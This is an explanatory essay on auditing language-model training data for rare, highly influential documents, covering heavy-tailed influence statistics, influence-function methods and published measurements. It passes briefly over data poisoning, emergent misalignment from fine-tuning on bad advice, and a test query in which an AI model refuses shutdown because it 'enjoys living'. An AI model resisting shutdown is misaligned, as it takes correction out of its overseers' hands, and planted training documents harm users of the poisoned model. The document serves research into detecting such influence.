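# Auditing Training Data for Rare Documents with Outsized Influence on Model Behavior

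## The problem: behavior that may depend on documents nobody has examined

Large language models get their abilities, and many of their habits, from text. A developer assembles a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. A data audit is an examination of the corpus meant to find which documents led to a worrying behavior in the finished model. Scoring a document takes computing time and corpora are enormous, so an auditor usually sees a small part of the corpus and has to reason about the rest.

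An auditor draws 5 million documents at random from a corpus of a billion, estimates how much each one contributes to a given model behavior, and finds nothing alarming. How much of the behavior could still come from the other 995 million?

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scanned just over 5 million passages of training text to see how unequally they affected a model. They acknowledged that they had searched only a fraction of the corpus, and thought it likely that they had missed passages more influential than any they printed. Missing influential documents is more worrying if somebody planted them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends mainly on how many documents the attacker plants, and much less on their share of the corpus.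 A larger corpus therefore makes planted documents harder to find, but not much less effective.

### What the auditor adds up

Here, a document is whatever unit of text the auditor scores. Grosse and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so a long article would count as several documents.

A behavior measure is a number, computed from the trained model, that rises as the behavior gets stronger. In one case, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. The measure is the log-probability that a model assigns to that refusal. A measure can also be a rate, such as how often a model gives misaligned answers after further training on bad advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looks for the training examples that raise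 or lower that rate.

The influence of a document d is the change in the behavior measure f that comes from having d in the training data:

I(d) = f(model trained with d) − f(model trained without d)

In the shutdown case, an influence of 1 means that one document raises the log-probability of the whole refusal by 1, which multiplies the refusal's probability by about 2.7. Nobody can retrain a large model a billion times to measure this directly, so auditors use attribution scores, which estimate influence without retraining. *GRASP* (2026), which presents one such scoring method, warns against treating a score as definitive evidence that a single document caused a behavior. The sampling problem would remain even if the scores were exact, so we can assume for now that they are.

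Influence depends on the model as well as the document. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the most and least influential examples differed from one model to another, so an audit of one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next one trained on the same text. The auditor also needs the model's actual training corpus. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to search an open substitute because the developers of the models it studied had not published theirs. Its results point to the kind of content that may have mattered, but they cannot show that any particular document was in the training data.

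Influence can be negative, since some documents make a behavior less likely. An auditor looking for causes of the behavior adds up only the positive part. The total positive influence is

T = Σ max(I(d), 0), summed over every document d in the corpus.

This total is somewhat crude. As Grosse and colleagues point out, if many documents raise or lower the measure roughly at random and their effects mostly cancel, counting only the increases overstates what those documents contribute. Deleting every document with positive influence also wouldn't necessarily lower f by exactly T, because the effect of one document can depend on which others are present. But T is a fixed quantity, so the auditor can ask what share of it comes from the 995 million documents.

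### The unexamined remainder and the unseen-size share

There are two ways to read that question, and they have very different answers.

Read literally, it refers to the unexamined remainder, the share of total influence that lies in documents the auditor has not scored. Under random sampling, each document has a 1 in 200 chance of being scored, so on average the sample holds 0.5 percent of total influence and the remainder is 99.5 percent, however evenly or unevenly influence is spread across the corpus. Scoring ten times as many documents would still leave 95 percent on average.

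A random sample resembles the corpus, so an auditor who scores one document in 200 can estimate the total positive influence, T, by multiplying the sample's total by 200. If the positive influences in the sample add up to 0.02, the estimate for the whole corpus is 4, of which 3.98 comes from documents nobody has scored. This is mostly not a problem, because the sample gives the auditor a fair idea of what those documents are like.

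This reasoning fails if some documents are both very influential and very rare. If only one document in 5 million exceeds a certain level of influence, a random sample of 5 million contains one such document on average, and about 37 percent of such samples contain none. The full corpus contains about 200. An auditor who has seen one of them, or none, has almost no direct evidence about how influential the others are. Tail influence is the influence held by the most influential documents, and the unseen-size share is the part of it that lies in documents above this level. That share can be negligible or large, depending on how unequal the influences are. Most of the difficulty in auditing from a sample comes from the unseen-size share.

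How the auditor chose the documents also matters. Random sampling is good for estimating a total, but it will miss any particular document 199 times out of 200. Targeted search, such as scoring only the documents that share vocabulary with the behavior, can be far better at finding individual influential documents. But documents picked because they looked suspicious don't represent the corpus, so multiplying their influence by 200 would give a meaningless figure. Targeted search also depends on the auditor guessing correctly what an influential document looks like. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the passages with the most influence on the shutdown refusal included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared little wording with the refusal.

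### Heights, fortunes and heavy tails

Whether the unseen-size share matters depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly documents become rarer as their influence grows. The standard comparison is between people's heights and their wealth.

Heights cluster around a typical value. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Measuring a few thousand people is therefore enough to estimate the combined height of a city with confidence, since no single resident could noticeably change the total. But a survey of a few thousand households could badly underestimate the city's total wealth, because it will probably miss the city's one billionaire, who may own more than all of the surveyed households combined.

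Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point with pairs of people. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 meters, the most likely split is 2.05 meters each, but if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. A large total of wealth usually comes from one enormous value, rather than from many moderately large ones as with height. Fortunes have a heavy tail, meaning that large values are common enough for a few of them to make up much of the total.

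Finding nothing alarming among 5 million document influence scores is very reassuring if influence is distributed like height, where no one is many times taller than average. It is much weaker evidence if influence is distributed like wealth, where a few people have far more than everyone else.

### The tail index

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, a power law that starts at some minimum value m. It is easiest to write in terms of the survival function, which is the probability that a randomly chosen document has influence X greater than x:

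P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x ≥ m

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, so a smaller α means large values thin out more slowly and the tail is heavier. Real data rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values, so analysts usually apply the model only above a threshold m.

The tail index α also determines which moments of the distribution are finite. The nth moment, the expected value of X^n, is finite only when n is less than α. The mean is therefore infinite when α is at most 1. When α is above 1 but at most 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Both are finite when α is above 2.

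The average influence of documents in a finite corpus is always finite if each document's influence is finite. An infinite mean is a property of the distribution from which the corpus is treated as one draw. Newman explains that the average of any real sample is finite, but it varies so much between samples that it is no guide to what another sample would give. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, sample averages do settle down as the sample grows, but slowly, and the usual margins of error don't apply.

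### How much the top documents hold

If influence follows a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the share of total influence held by the top fraction q of documents has an exact formula. Taleb and Douady (2014) derive it in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*.

First find the level h that a fraction q of documents exceeds. Setting (h/m)^(−α) = q gives h = m·q^(−1/α). Next find how much influence lies above h. The probability density, which is the rate at which the survival function falls, is α·m^α·x^(−α−1). Multiplying it by x and integrating from h upward gives

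α/(α−1) · m^α · h^(1−α)

per document in the corpus. Integrating from m instead gives the mean over all documents, α·m/(α−1). Dividing the first result by the second leaves (h/m)^(1−α), and substituting for h yields

top share = q^((α−1)/α)

The minimum m cancels, so the share depends only on q and α. As a check, a formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives a tail index of about 1.16 for Pareto's observation that 20 percent of the population of Italy owned 80 percent of the land. At that value, the top 1 percent would own about 53 percent of the land.

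The values of q that matter most for the audit are the top 1 percent and the top 1 in 5 million. The second matters because a sample of 5 million documents would contain, on average, only one document from that group. If the Pareto form held for every document with positive influence, the share at the second value would be the unseen-size share.

| Tail index α | Variance | Share held by top 1 percent | Share held by top 1 in 5 million |
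|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | infinite | 65.8% | 24.6% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | finite | 4.6% | 0.003% |

At α = 1.1, about 200 documents out of a billion would account for a quarter of the total in expectation, and the auditor would probably have seen at most one or two of them. At α = 3, the same 200 documents would account for a negligible share. In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) calculates a closely related quantity, the part of the mean that lies above the largest value observed in a sample. For α = 1.1 and 5 million observations, Taleb's formula gives 23.5 percent. For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that heights roughly follow, Taleb finds that this part is immaterial compared with ordinary sampling error.

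These figures depend heavily on α, the tail index, which here always means the exponent of the survival function. Many authors instead quote the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. Newman, for example, lists a density exponent of 2.09 for American fortunes above about $600 million. The tail index is therefore 1.09, and the top 1 percent of those fortunes would hold about 68 percent of their combined value. A reader who took 2.09 for the tail index would get 9 percent. Grosse and colleagues mix the two conventions in their work on training data. They write their power law with a survival exponent but use the density exponent's rule for which moments are infinite.

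Reading the top share directly off the sample, without a statistical model, gives an answer that is too low on average. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, where the true share of the top 1 percent is 65.8 percent. The share averaged 40.5 percent in samples of a thousand, 58.1 percent in samples of a million, and 60.7 percent in samples of 100 million. The missing influence belongs to values so rare that most samples don't include them. Scaling up the sample to estimate T also usually gives too low an answer. The estimate is right on average only because an occasional sample includes an extremely large value and comes out far too high. In Taleb's simulation with α = 1.25 and samples of a thousand, about 80 percent of the sample means fell below the true mean.

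Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the distribution's parameters first and calculating the share from those. The auditor can then use the moderately large values they have seen to estimate the contribution of the very large ones they haven't. But the calculated share depends heavily on α. If the auditor can't tell whether α is 1.1 or 1.5, they don't know whether the missing documents hold a quarter of the influence or less than a hundredth.

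## How a document's influence is measured

To estimate the tail index, an auditor first needs an influence value for every sampled document. Retraining the model without each document in turn is too expensive, since a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

Measuring influence by retraining would be hard even for one document, because training is partly random. Developers start from random parameter values and present documents in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one document from a large corpus barely shifts that distribution, so detecting the shift takes many runs. Suppose f varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the document's influence is 0.01. Reducing the standard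 error of the estimated influence to 0.005 would take 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it.

Influence therefore has to mean a difference between two averages over many possible runs, which misses a document's effect on how much the runs vary. In a small regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions much less consistent from run to run. An auditor might care about a document like that, but it would add little to the total T.

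### Influence functions

An influence function estimates a document's effect from a single trained model. It calculates how that model would change if the document were given slightly more or less weight in training, rather than removed.

Let L(d, θ) be the loss on document d, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts it. Training on N documents looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss, J(θ). If document d gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes this instead:

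J(θ) + ε·L(d, θ)

At the new minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε·∇L(d, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(d, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. The last step is to convert the change in parameters into a change in behavior, using the gradient of f:

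df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

Adding one copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, so I(d) is approximately this expression divided by N. Removing a copy gives the same number with the opposite sign.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the document's loss has a slope of −4, f has a slope of 3, and the curvature is 2. Then df/dε = −3 × (1/2) × (−4) = 6, and in a corpus of a thousand documents the influence is 0.006. If the curvature were 20, the rest of the corpus would resist changes to the parameter ten times as strongly, and the influence would be 0.0006.

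The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. Large models have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so H may have no inverse or may have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation without negative curvature, and added a small constant to keep it invertible. The score then estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the effect of training a little more on the document while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and to its outputs on other data. Since the PBRF describes a local adjustment to a finished model, the score could easily miss a document whose influence came from helping the model form a new internal mechanism early in training.

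Influence functions can also be justified without assuming a single best solution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues analyzed a document's effect through every step of training. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, including step sizes that shrink over time, this effect approaches the influence function in runs that end at a local minimum, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90 percent late in training. This is encouraging, but the task was much simpler than training a language model.

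### EK-FAC and gradient similarity

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have more than 10²¹ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible with two simplifications. It ignores interactions between different layers of the network, and within each layer it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two matrices have a million each. The eigenvalue correction, which plain K-FAC lacks, then re-estimates from data how strong the curvature is along each of the million directions that those matrices define.

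The auditor fits the curvature once per model and computes ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once per behavior. After that, each score takes only the document's gradient and one multiplication. But calculating gradients for every document in the corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues compressed the behavior gradients so that one pass over the documents could score them for hundreds of behaviors, which reduced the compute needed per behavior.

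Gradient similarity takes less compute because it ignores curvature, replacing H with the identity matrix. A document then scores highly if its gradient aligns with the behavior's gradient. In the one-parameter example, the score would be the same whether the curvature was 2 or 20. When Grosse and colleagues tried this on pretraining data, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the behavior. The difference in quality can be much smaller in fine-tuning, where *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient similarity.

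### Turning a behavior into a score

All these methods need f to have a gradient. The log-probability of a fixed response has one, but the rate of misaligned answers doesn't, because a judge has to read each answer and count the misaligned ones.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score how aligned each answer was. It subtracted the question's average score from each answer's score, then weighted the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the difference. The combined gradient separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and the effects of features common to both, such as being written in English, largely cancel.

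In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead took f to be the strength of the model's internal activation along a direction that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". They argue that scores based on a single response tend to pick out documents with similar wording, when the auditor usually cares about the trait.

What a score of 1 means also depends on the choice of f. In the shutdown case, it means a rise of 1 in the log-probability of the whole refusal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response. On that scale, an increase of 1 for a 60-token response would multiply its probability by e⁶⁰.

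Some scores can't be read as amounts of influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) rescales every gradient to length 1 so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* does something similar. The rescaling may well improve a ranking, but it keeps scores between −1 and 1, so they can't follow a power law however heavy the tail of the true influences is. An auditor who wants to fit a tail needs scores without this rescaling, but most of the recent evidence on rankings is about rescaled scores.

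### How well the scores hold up

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared scores for 500 training examples with the PBRF, on several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as those from the older iterative method, with a fraction of the computation, and better than gradient similarity. EK-FAC therefore approximated the PBRF closely, but the comparison didn't establish whether the PBRF matches what happens in training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that influence functions performed relatively poorly across various tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation.

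In more direct tests in 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences had made the difference. They checked how many of the ten sentences each method scored highest were among the removed sentences. With the best method, the share ranged from 86 percent for one pattern (sentences like "there are few cars") to about 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", although simple keyword matching found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35 percent. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest.

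Many of the apparent misses were related to the target. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model learn "the boy hurt himself". So a high score usually points to something relevant, at least in small models. But the experiment tested which sentences scored highest, not whether a sentence with twice the score had twice the effect.

Different methods also rank documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately with each other, but gradient methods agreed little with those based on internal states, text embeddings or shared words. There is no particular reason to expect two methods that disagree about individual documents to produce the same tail index, though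 they could.

Luo and colleagues report the most worrying result for an audit. They scored fine-tuning examples for their effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then deleted or double-weighted the examples at either end of the ranking. Across four models, the effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. A follow-up on refusing harmful requests had similar results. One model scored 0.841 on a refusal benchmark. Deleting the examples ranked most helpful lowered this to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806.

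The scores did help identify where to intervene. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts of those "helpful" examples but replaced the responses with ones that encouraged compliance, the benchmark score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. But an audit adds up the effects of unaltered documents, and for that purpose the scores did no better than chance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* had more success with deletion, averaging results over 12 training runs per filtered dataset. Its training examples all gave bad advice, which may have made the effects easier to detect than in a general fine-tuning set.

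Reinforcement learning adds further problems, because the model learns from its own sampled responses. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behavior by rewarding a small model for answering one nonsense word with another. Gradient-based scores appeared to locate the responsible training steps at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behavior, did as well or better in two of three runs. Attempts to identify individual responses gave different answers across runs, and even across samples from the same model. The study used only one small model, but the comparison with gradient size takes little compute and any auditor could make it. Without it, a heavy tail of scores might only mean that some documents have very large gradients.

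### What errors do to the tail

These tests mostly produce correlations, rankings and hit rates, but an auditor fitting a tail needs the size and distribution of the errors. The figures below are calculations from simple error models, not measurements.

Start with additive error, where the score is the true influence plus a random amount. If influence has a power-law tail and the error has a much lighter one, such as a bell curve, the tail index of the scores is the same as that of the influences. Far enough out, a score can hardly be large unless the influence is. (If the error has the heavier tail, the scores take on the error's index.)

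But real samples are finite, so error can still distort the estimated tail. Suppose the error has standard deviation σ, nearly all of 5 million documents have negligible influence, and 50 have a true influence above 3σ. Error alone will put about 6,750 documents above 3σ, so an auditor who fits the tail from there will mostly be fitting error, and will get a tail index above 10 even if the true one is 1.5. Fitting from 5σ gives roughly 1.6, and from 10σ roughly 1.5. These higher thresholds leave fewer documents to fit, since only about 23 of the 50 lie above 5σ and 8 above 10σ.

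Multiplicative error is worse, because raising the threshold doesn't remove it. Suppose each score is the document's true influence times an independent random factor. If the influences have tail index α and the factor has tail index β, the scores have the smaller of the two indices. Even if all the true influences were below a modest limit, a factor with β = 1.5 would give the scores a tail index of 1.5. The auditor would conclude that a few unseen documents might hold much of the influence, when no such documents exist.

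The factor can be misleading even without a power-law tail. Suppose every document has the same influence, and the natural logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2, so that scores are typically off by a factor of about 7. The top 1 in 10,000 scores would then look much like a power law with an index of about 2.

Errors in influence scores can also make a heavy tail look lighter. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compared standard influence scores with actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and found that the scores typically underestimated the effect of removing data. For this kind of model, dividing each score by 1 − h largely fixes the problem. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the fit at that point depends more on the example itself. At a leverage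 of 0.9, the corrected effect is ten times the score. Unusual examples tend to have high leverage, so the scores may be least accurate for the rare documents an audit is looking for. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins planted mislabeled images in the training data, and the standard scores tended to understate the effect of these images. As an extreme case, if leverage were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correction factor would have a tail index of 1. Scores with a tail index of 3 could then come from influences with an index of 1, which is a much heavier tail. How much leverage single documents have in a large language model is an open question.

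Even when errors don't change the tail index, the highest scores are too high on average, because documents whose errors raise their scores are more likely to reach the top. With additive error and α = 1.5, a document that scores 5σ has a true influence about 10 percent lower on average, and this percentage shrinks at higher scores. With multiplicative error, it doesn't shrink. If the logarithm of the error factor has a standard deviation of 1, the typical top-scored document has less than a quarter of its estimated influence, and the number of documents above any high threshold is about three times too large.

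### Checking the top scores

An auditor can estimate these errors by measuring the effects of some top-scored documents with a second method. For example, if 500 documents score above the threshold, the auditor could individually test 40 of them, chosen at random, and 40 lower-scoring documents with equally large gradients.

Fully retraining a model to measure a single document's effect takes too much compute, and the result is too noisy. A test that takes less compute continues training the finished model for a short time, once with the document and once without, keeping the random seed and the order of the other data the same so that most of the noise cancels. Unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to undo a document's effect, is another option. Both methods measure something closer to the PBRF than to the effect of removing the document from the start of training. The auditor could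 also fully retrain a smaller model without a set of top-scored documents, and again without a random set of the same size, although the effect of removing documents together may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

The typical ratio of measured effect to score corrects the upward bias, because errors in the new measurements didn't affect which documents ranked highest. If the ratios are mostly within a factor of two of each other, the tail of the scores is probably a fair guide to the tail of the influences. If they range over several orders of magnitude, or if lower-scoring documents with large gradients have effects as big as the top-scoring ones, the auditor shouldn't trust a tail index fitted to the scores.

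A test of 40 documents can't rule out rare, extreme errors. If none of the 40 ratios is extreme, up to about 7 percent of the top-scored documents could still have extreme ones, at 95 percent confidence. Testing only high-scoring documents also misses influential ones that the method scores too low, so some unusual documents with low scores are worth testing too.

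## What measurements show about how concentrated influence is

Only a few research teams have measured how unequal influence is by scoring millions of documents or retraining models many times. Some looked at the shape of the tail of the influence distribution, while others removed data to see what changed or averaged scores over whole regions of a corpus. Their results can seem contradictory, partly because influence can be very unequal even when no single document matters much.

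### The tail in pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues scored their 5 million passages without first filtering them for relevance, then looked at the top 500 scores for each of eight queries. A query is a prompt with a fixed response, such as the shutdown question and the assistant's refusal. For most queries, a power law fitted these 500 scores better than any of the six other distributions they tried, including the exponential, the Weibull and the generalized extreme value distribution.

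The researchers also tested each power law on its own, because the best of several fits can still be a poor one. They measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, generated artificial samples from the curve, and counted how often a sample had a larger gap than the real data. By a common rule of thumb, a power law is implausible if this happens 10 percent of the time or less. It happened 92 percent of the time for the shutdown query, but 1 percent of the time for two other queries, and another was right at the cutoff.

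This is good evidence that the tail is heavy, but weaker evidence that it is a power law. The six alternatives tested didn't include the log-normal distribution, which can look like a power law over a limited range. A log-normal tail eventually thins out faster than any power law, so an audit would have less influence left to find in the documents nobody has seen.

Grosse and colleagues also measured concentration in a model with 22 billion parameters. The most influential 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers suspect that these figures understate the concentration, because the total also includes effects that mostly cancel.

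### What the exponents mean

Grosse and colleagues report fitted exponents for three of the queries: 2.1 for a query about paperclips, 2.28 for the shutdown query and 2.57 for a query about water. Grosse and colleagues mix the two conventions, so these numbers could be either tail indices or density exponents. All three distributions have finite variance if the numbers are tail indices, but infinite variance if they are density exponents, because the tail indices would then be 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57.

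The exponents are more likely to be density exponents than tail indices. Grosse and colleagues write that all three distributions have an infinite standard deviation, and they treat the moments of the other five queries the same way. They require the exponent to be above 1, which a density exponent must be but a tail index need not be. Their goodness-of-fit test follows a 2009 method by Clauset and colleagues, who define the exponent in terms of the density.

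It isn't certain, though. The printed formula uses a tail index, and the appendix on goodness of fit explains the test but not how the exponents were estimated. Some statistical software reports the tail index for a fit like this and some reports the density exponent, so the mistake could be in the formula or in the statements about moments. The scores could show which is wrong, because the largest of the 500 would typically be a few hundred times the smallest with a tail index of 1.1, but only about 20 times with an index of 2.1. This is worth checking before relying on the exponents.

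The choice makes a big difference to an auditor. The formula for top shares also works within the tail alone. If the tail is everything above the 500th-highest score, setting q to 1/500 gives the unseen-size share. This is the share of the tail's influence that comes from passages more influential than any the sample could be expected to contain. The shares below are calculated from the published exponents, not measured.

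| Query | Reported exponent | Tail index, if the exponent is for the density | Unseen-size share on that reading | Unseen-size share if the reported exponent is the tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips (long version) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 57% | 4% |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 1.28 | 26% | 3% |
| Water | 2.57 | 1.57 | 10% | 2% |

The water query was one of the two that failed the goodness-of-fit test, so its row deserves little weight on either reading. For the other five queries, Grosse and colleagues report that the third or fourth moment is typically infinite. On the density reading, this means tail indices of roughly 2 to 4 and unseen-size shares below 5 percent. The worrying cases are therefore a minority, but they include an AI assistant refusing to be shut down, a behavior an auditor might well be asked about.

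Working out the tail index from the share of influence held by the top 1 percent, instead of fitting the tail, can be misleading. If influence followed a Pareto distribution throughout, shares of 12 to 52 percent would imply tail indices between about 1.85 and 1.17. An index of 2 or more would imply a share of 10 percent or less, but the share was higher for every query tested on the 22-billion-parameter model. The two methods probably disagree because the top 1 percent contains about 50,000 passages, a hundred times as many as the 500 used in the fit. Influence can be very unequal across those 50,000 passages and still have a fairly light tail at the extreme, where the unseen documents are.

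### Why a heavy tail doesn't need a dominant document

None of the eight queries had a passage with an influence above 1, and few passages had an influence above 0.1. An influence of 0.1 multiplies the probability of the response by about 1.1. A response of several sentences has a log-probability far below −1, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many passages rather than from one or a handful.

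This is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose influence in a corpus of a billion documents follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.28. The top 1 percent of documents would account for about 36 percent of the total, but the most influential document would typically account for only about 0.3 percent. With an index of 1.1, it would typically account for about 2 percent. A single document is likely to account for a large share only if the index is below or very close to 1.

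Larger models also seem to depend less on any one passage. For a query in which a user asks an AI assistant whether to trade a little harmlessness for more helpfulness, the top passage that Grosse and colleagues show has an influence of 0.681 on a model with 810 million parameters and 0.126 on one with 52 billion. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the figures are 0.122 and 0.055.

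A math word problem produced an influence above 1 on the smaller model (1.089), but the top passages for that query were repetitions of meaningless tokens. Grosse and colleagues noticed more generally that passages whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and they couldn't tell whether this was an error in the method. If it was, the error could also have made the measured tails look heavier than they are.

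### Bad advice: unequal but redundant

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tested its scores by retraining. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were rare before fine-tuning and made up about 45 percent of answers afterwards.

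The researchers then removed 20 percent of the examples and fine-tuned the model again. Each result comes from 12 runs, which combined four random initializations with three orderings of the data. Removing random examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential examples lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful had no significant effect.

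The examples clearly differ in influence, but the behavior doesn't depend on the most influential fifth. Without those 1,180 examples, the model still showed nearly nine-tenths of its original misalignment. Even a random 5 percent of the examples (295) produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. The misalignment rate reached as much as 60 percent with the most influential 5 percent and was about 20 percent with the least influential 5 percent.

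Training once on 1 percent of the examples had very little effect, as expected, since 59 examples provide only about four updates to the model. When the researchers repeated the examples until the number of updates matched the full run, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the original misalignment, while the least influential 1 percent produced hardly any.

A set of documents can therefore be enough to cause a behavior without being necessary for it. Removing any one of those 59 examples from the full set might change very little, because thousands of others have much the same effect.

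The differences between examples were also gradual. The researchers sorted the data by score, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate mostly rose from group to group, from about 20 points below the rate for a random group to about 20 points above it. If a small set of examples had caused all the misalignment, one group would have had a much higher rate than the other nine, which would have had similar rates.

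But this doesn't give the auditor a tail index. One extreme example could easily go unnoticed among the 590 in each group, and the rescaled scores can't be used to fit a tail. The results might also differ in mixed data. When half of the advice was good, training on a random 20 percent produced misalignment, but training on the least influential 20 percent did not. A pretraining corpus is far more mixed than that, so influence on this behavior is probably much more unequal there.

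### Facts and reasoning

Some behaviors depend more on individual documents than others. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning. They scored the influence of 5 million documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries per model. They divided each score by the information content of the response, measured in nats (a response with a log-probability of −30 contains 30 nats), because longer responses would otherwise tend to get larger scores.

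Influence per nat was usually higher for factual questions than for reasoning questions, and it varied more from one factual question to another. This makes sense if a model's answer to a factual question depends on the few documents that state the fact. The researchers looked for the answer in the top 500 documents for each question. They found it for 55 percent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, but almost never for reasoning questions, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Documents that helped with one problem about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope problems, often because they explained the method or implemented it in code.

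An auditor who samples documents at random is therefore more likely to miss influential ones when studying factual behavior than when studying reasoning. Ruis and colleagues note that whether their own sample included highly influential documents depended more on chance for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

Ruis and colleagues also found that, for the larger model, the power laws were slightly steeper for reasoning than for facts, so the top documents held a larger percentage of the total positive influence. (They plotted influence against rank, where the slope is 1/α, so a steeper line means a heavier tail, whereas on a plot of the survival function it would mean a lighter one.) This is compatible with each document having a small influence on reasoning, because some can still have far more than others. Ruis and colleagues had expected facts to have the steeper power laws.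 They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. But they warn that the difference could be noise, because the top document for the reasoning query with the steepest power law was unrelated to the question, and the smaller model showed no such difference across all queries.

Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models learned to reason from documents so rare that the sample contained none of the important ones, which is the possibility that matters most for an audit. They think this is unlikely, because the most influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps that were not influential. This argument is convincing for two-step arithmetic, which huge numbers of web pages demonstrate, but it would be much less convincing for a behavior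 that only a few documents in the corpus display.

### Regions of a corpus

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged influence scores over groups of documents because they considered scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret. They studied OLMo 3 7B, whose public training corpus contains about 1.26 billion documents after deduplication. They sorted most of these by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 regions. They sampled 10,000 documents from nearly every region and calculated each region's average influence on four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA (which covers everyday social situations), a science reasoning test, and two tests of knowledge.

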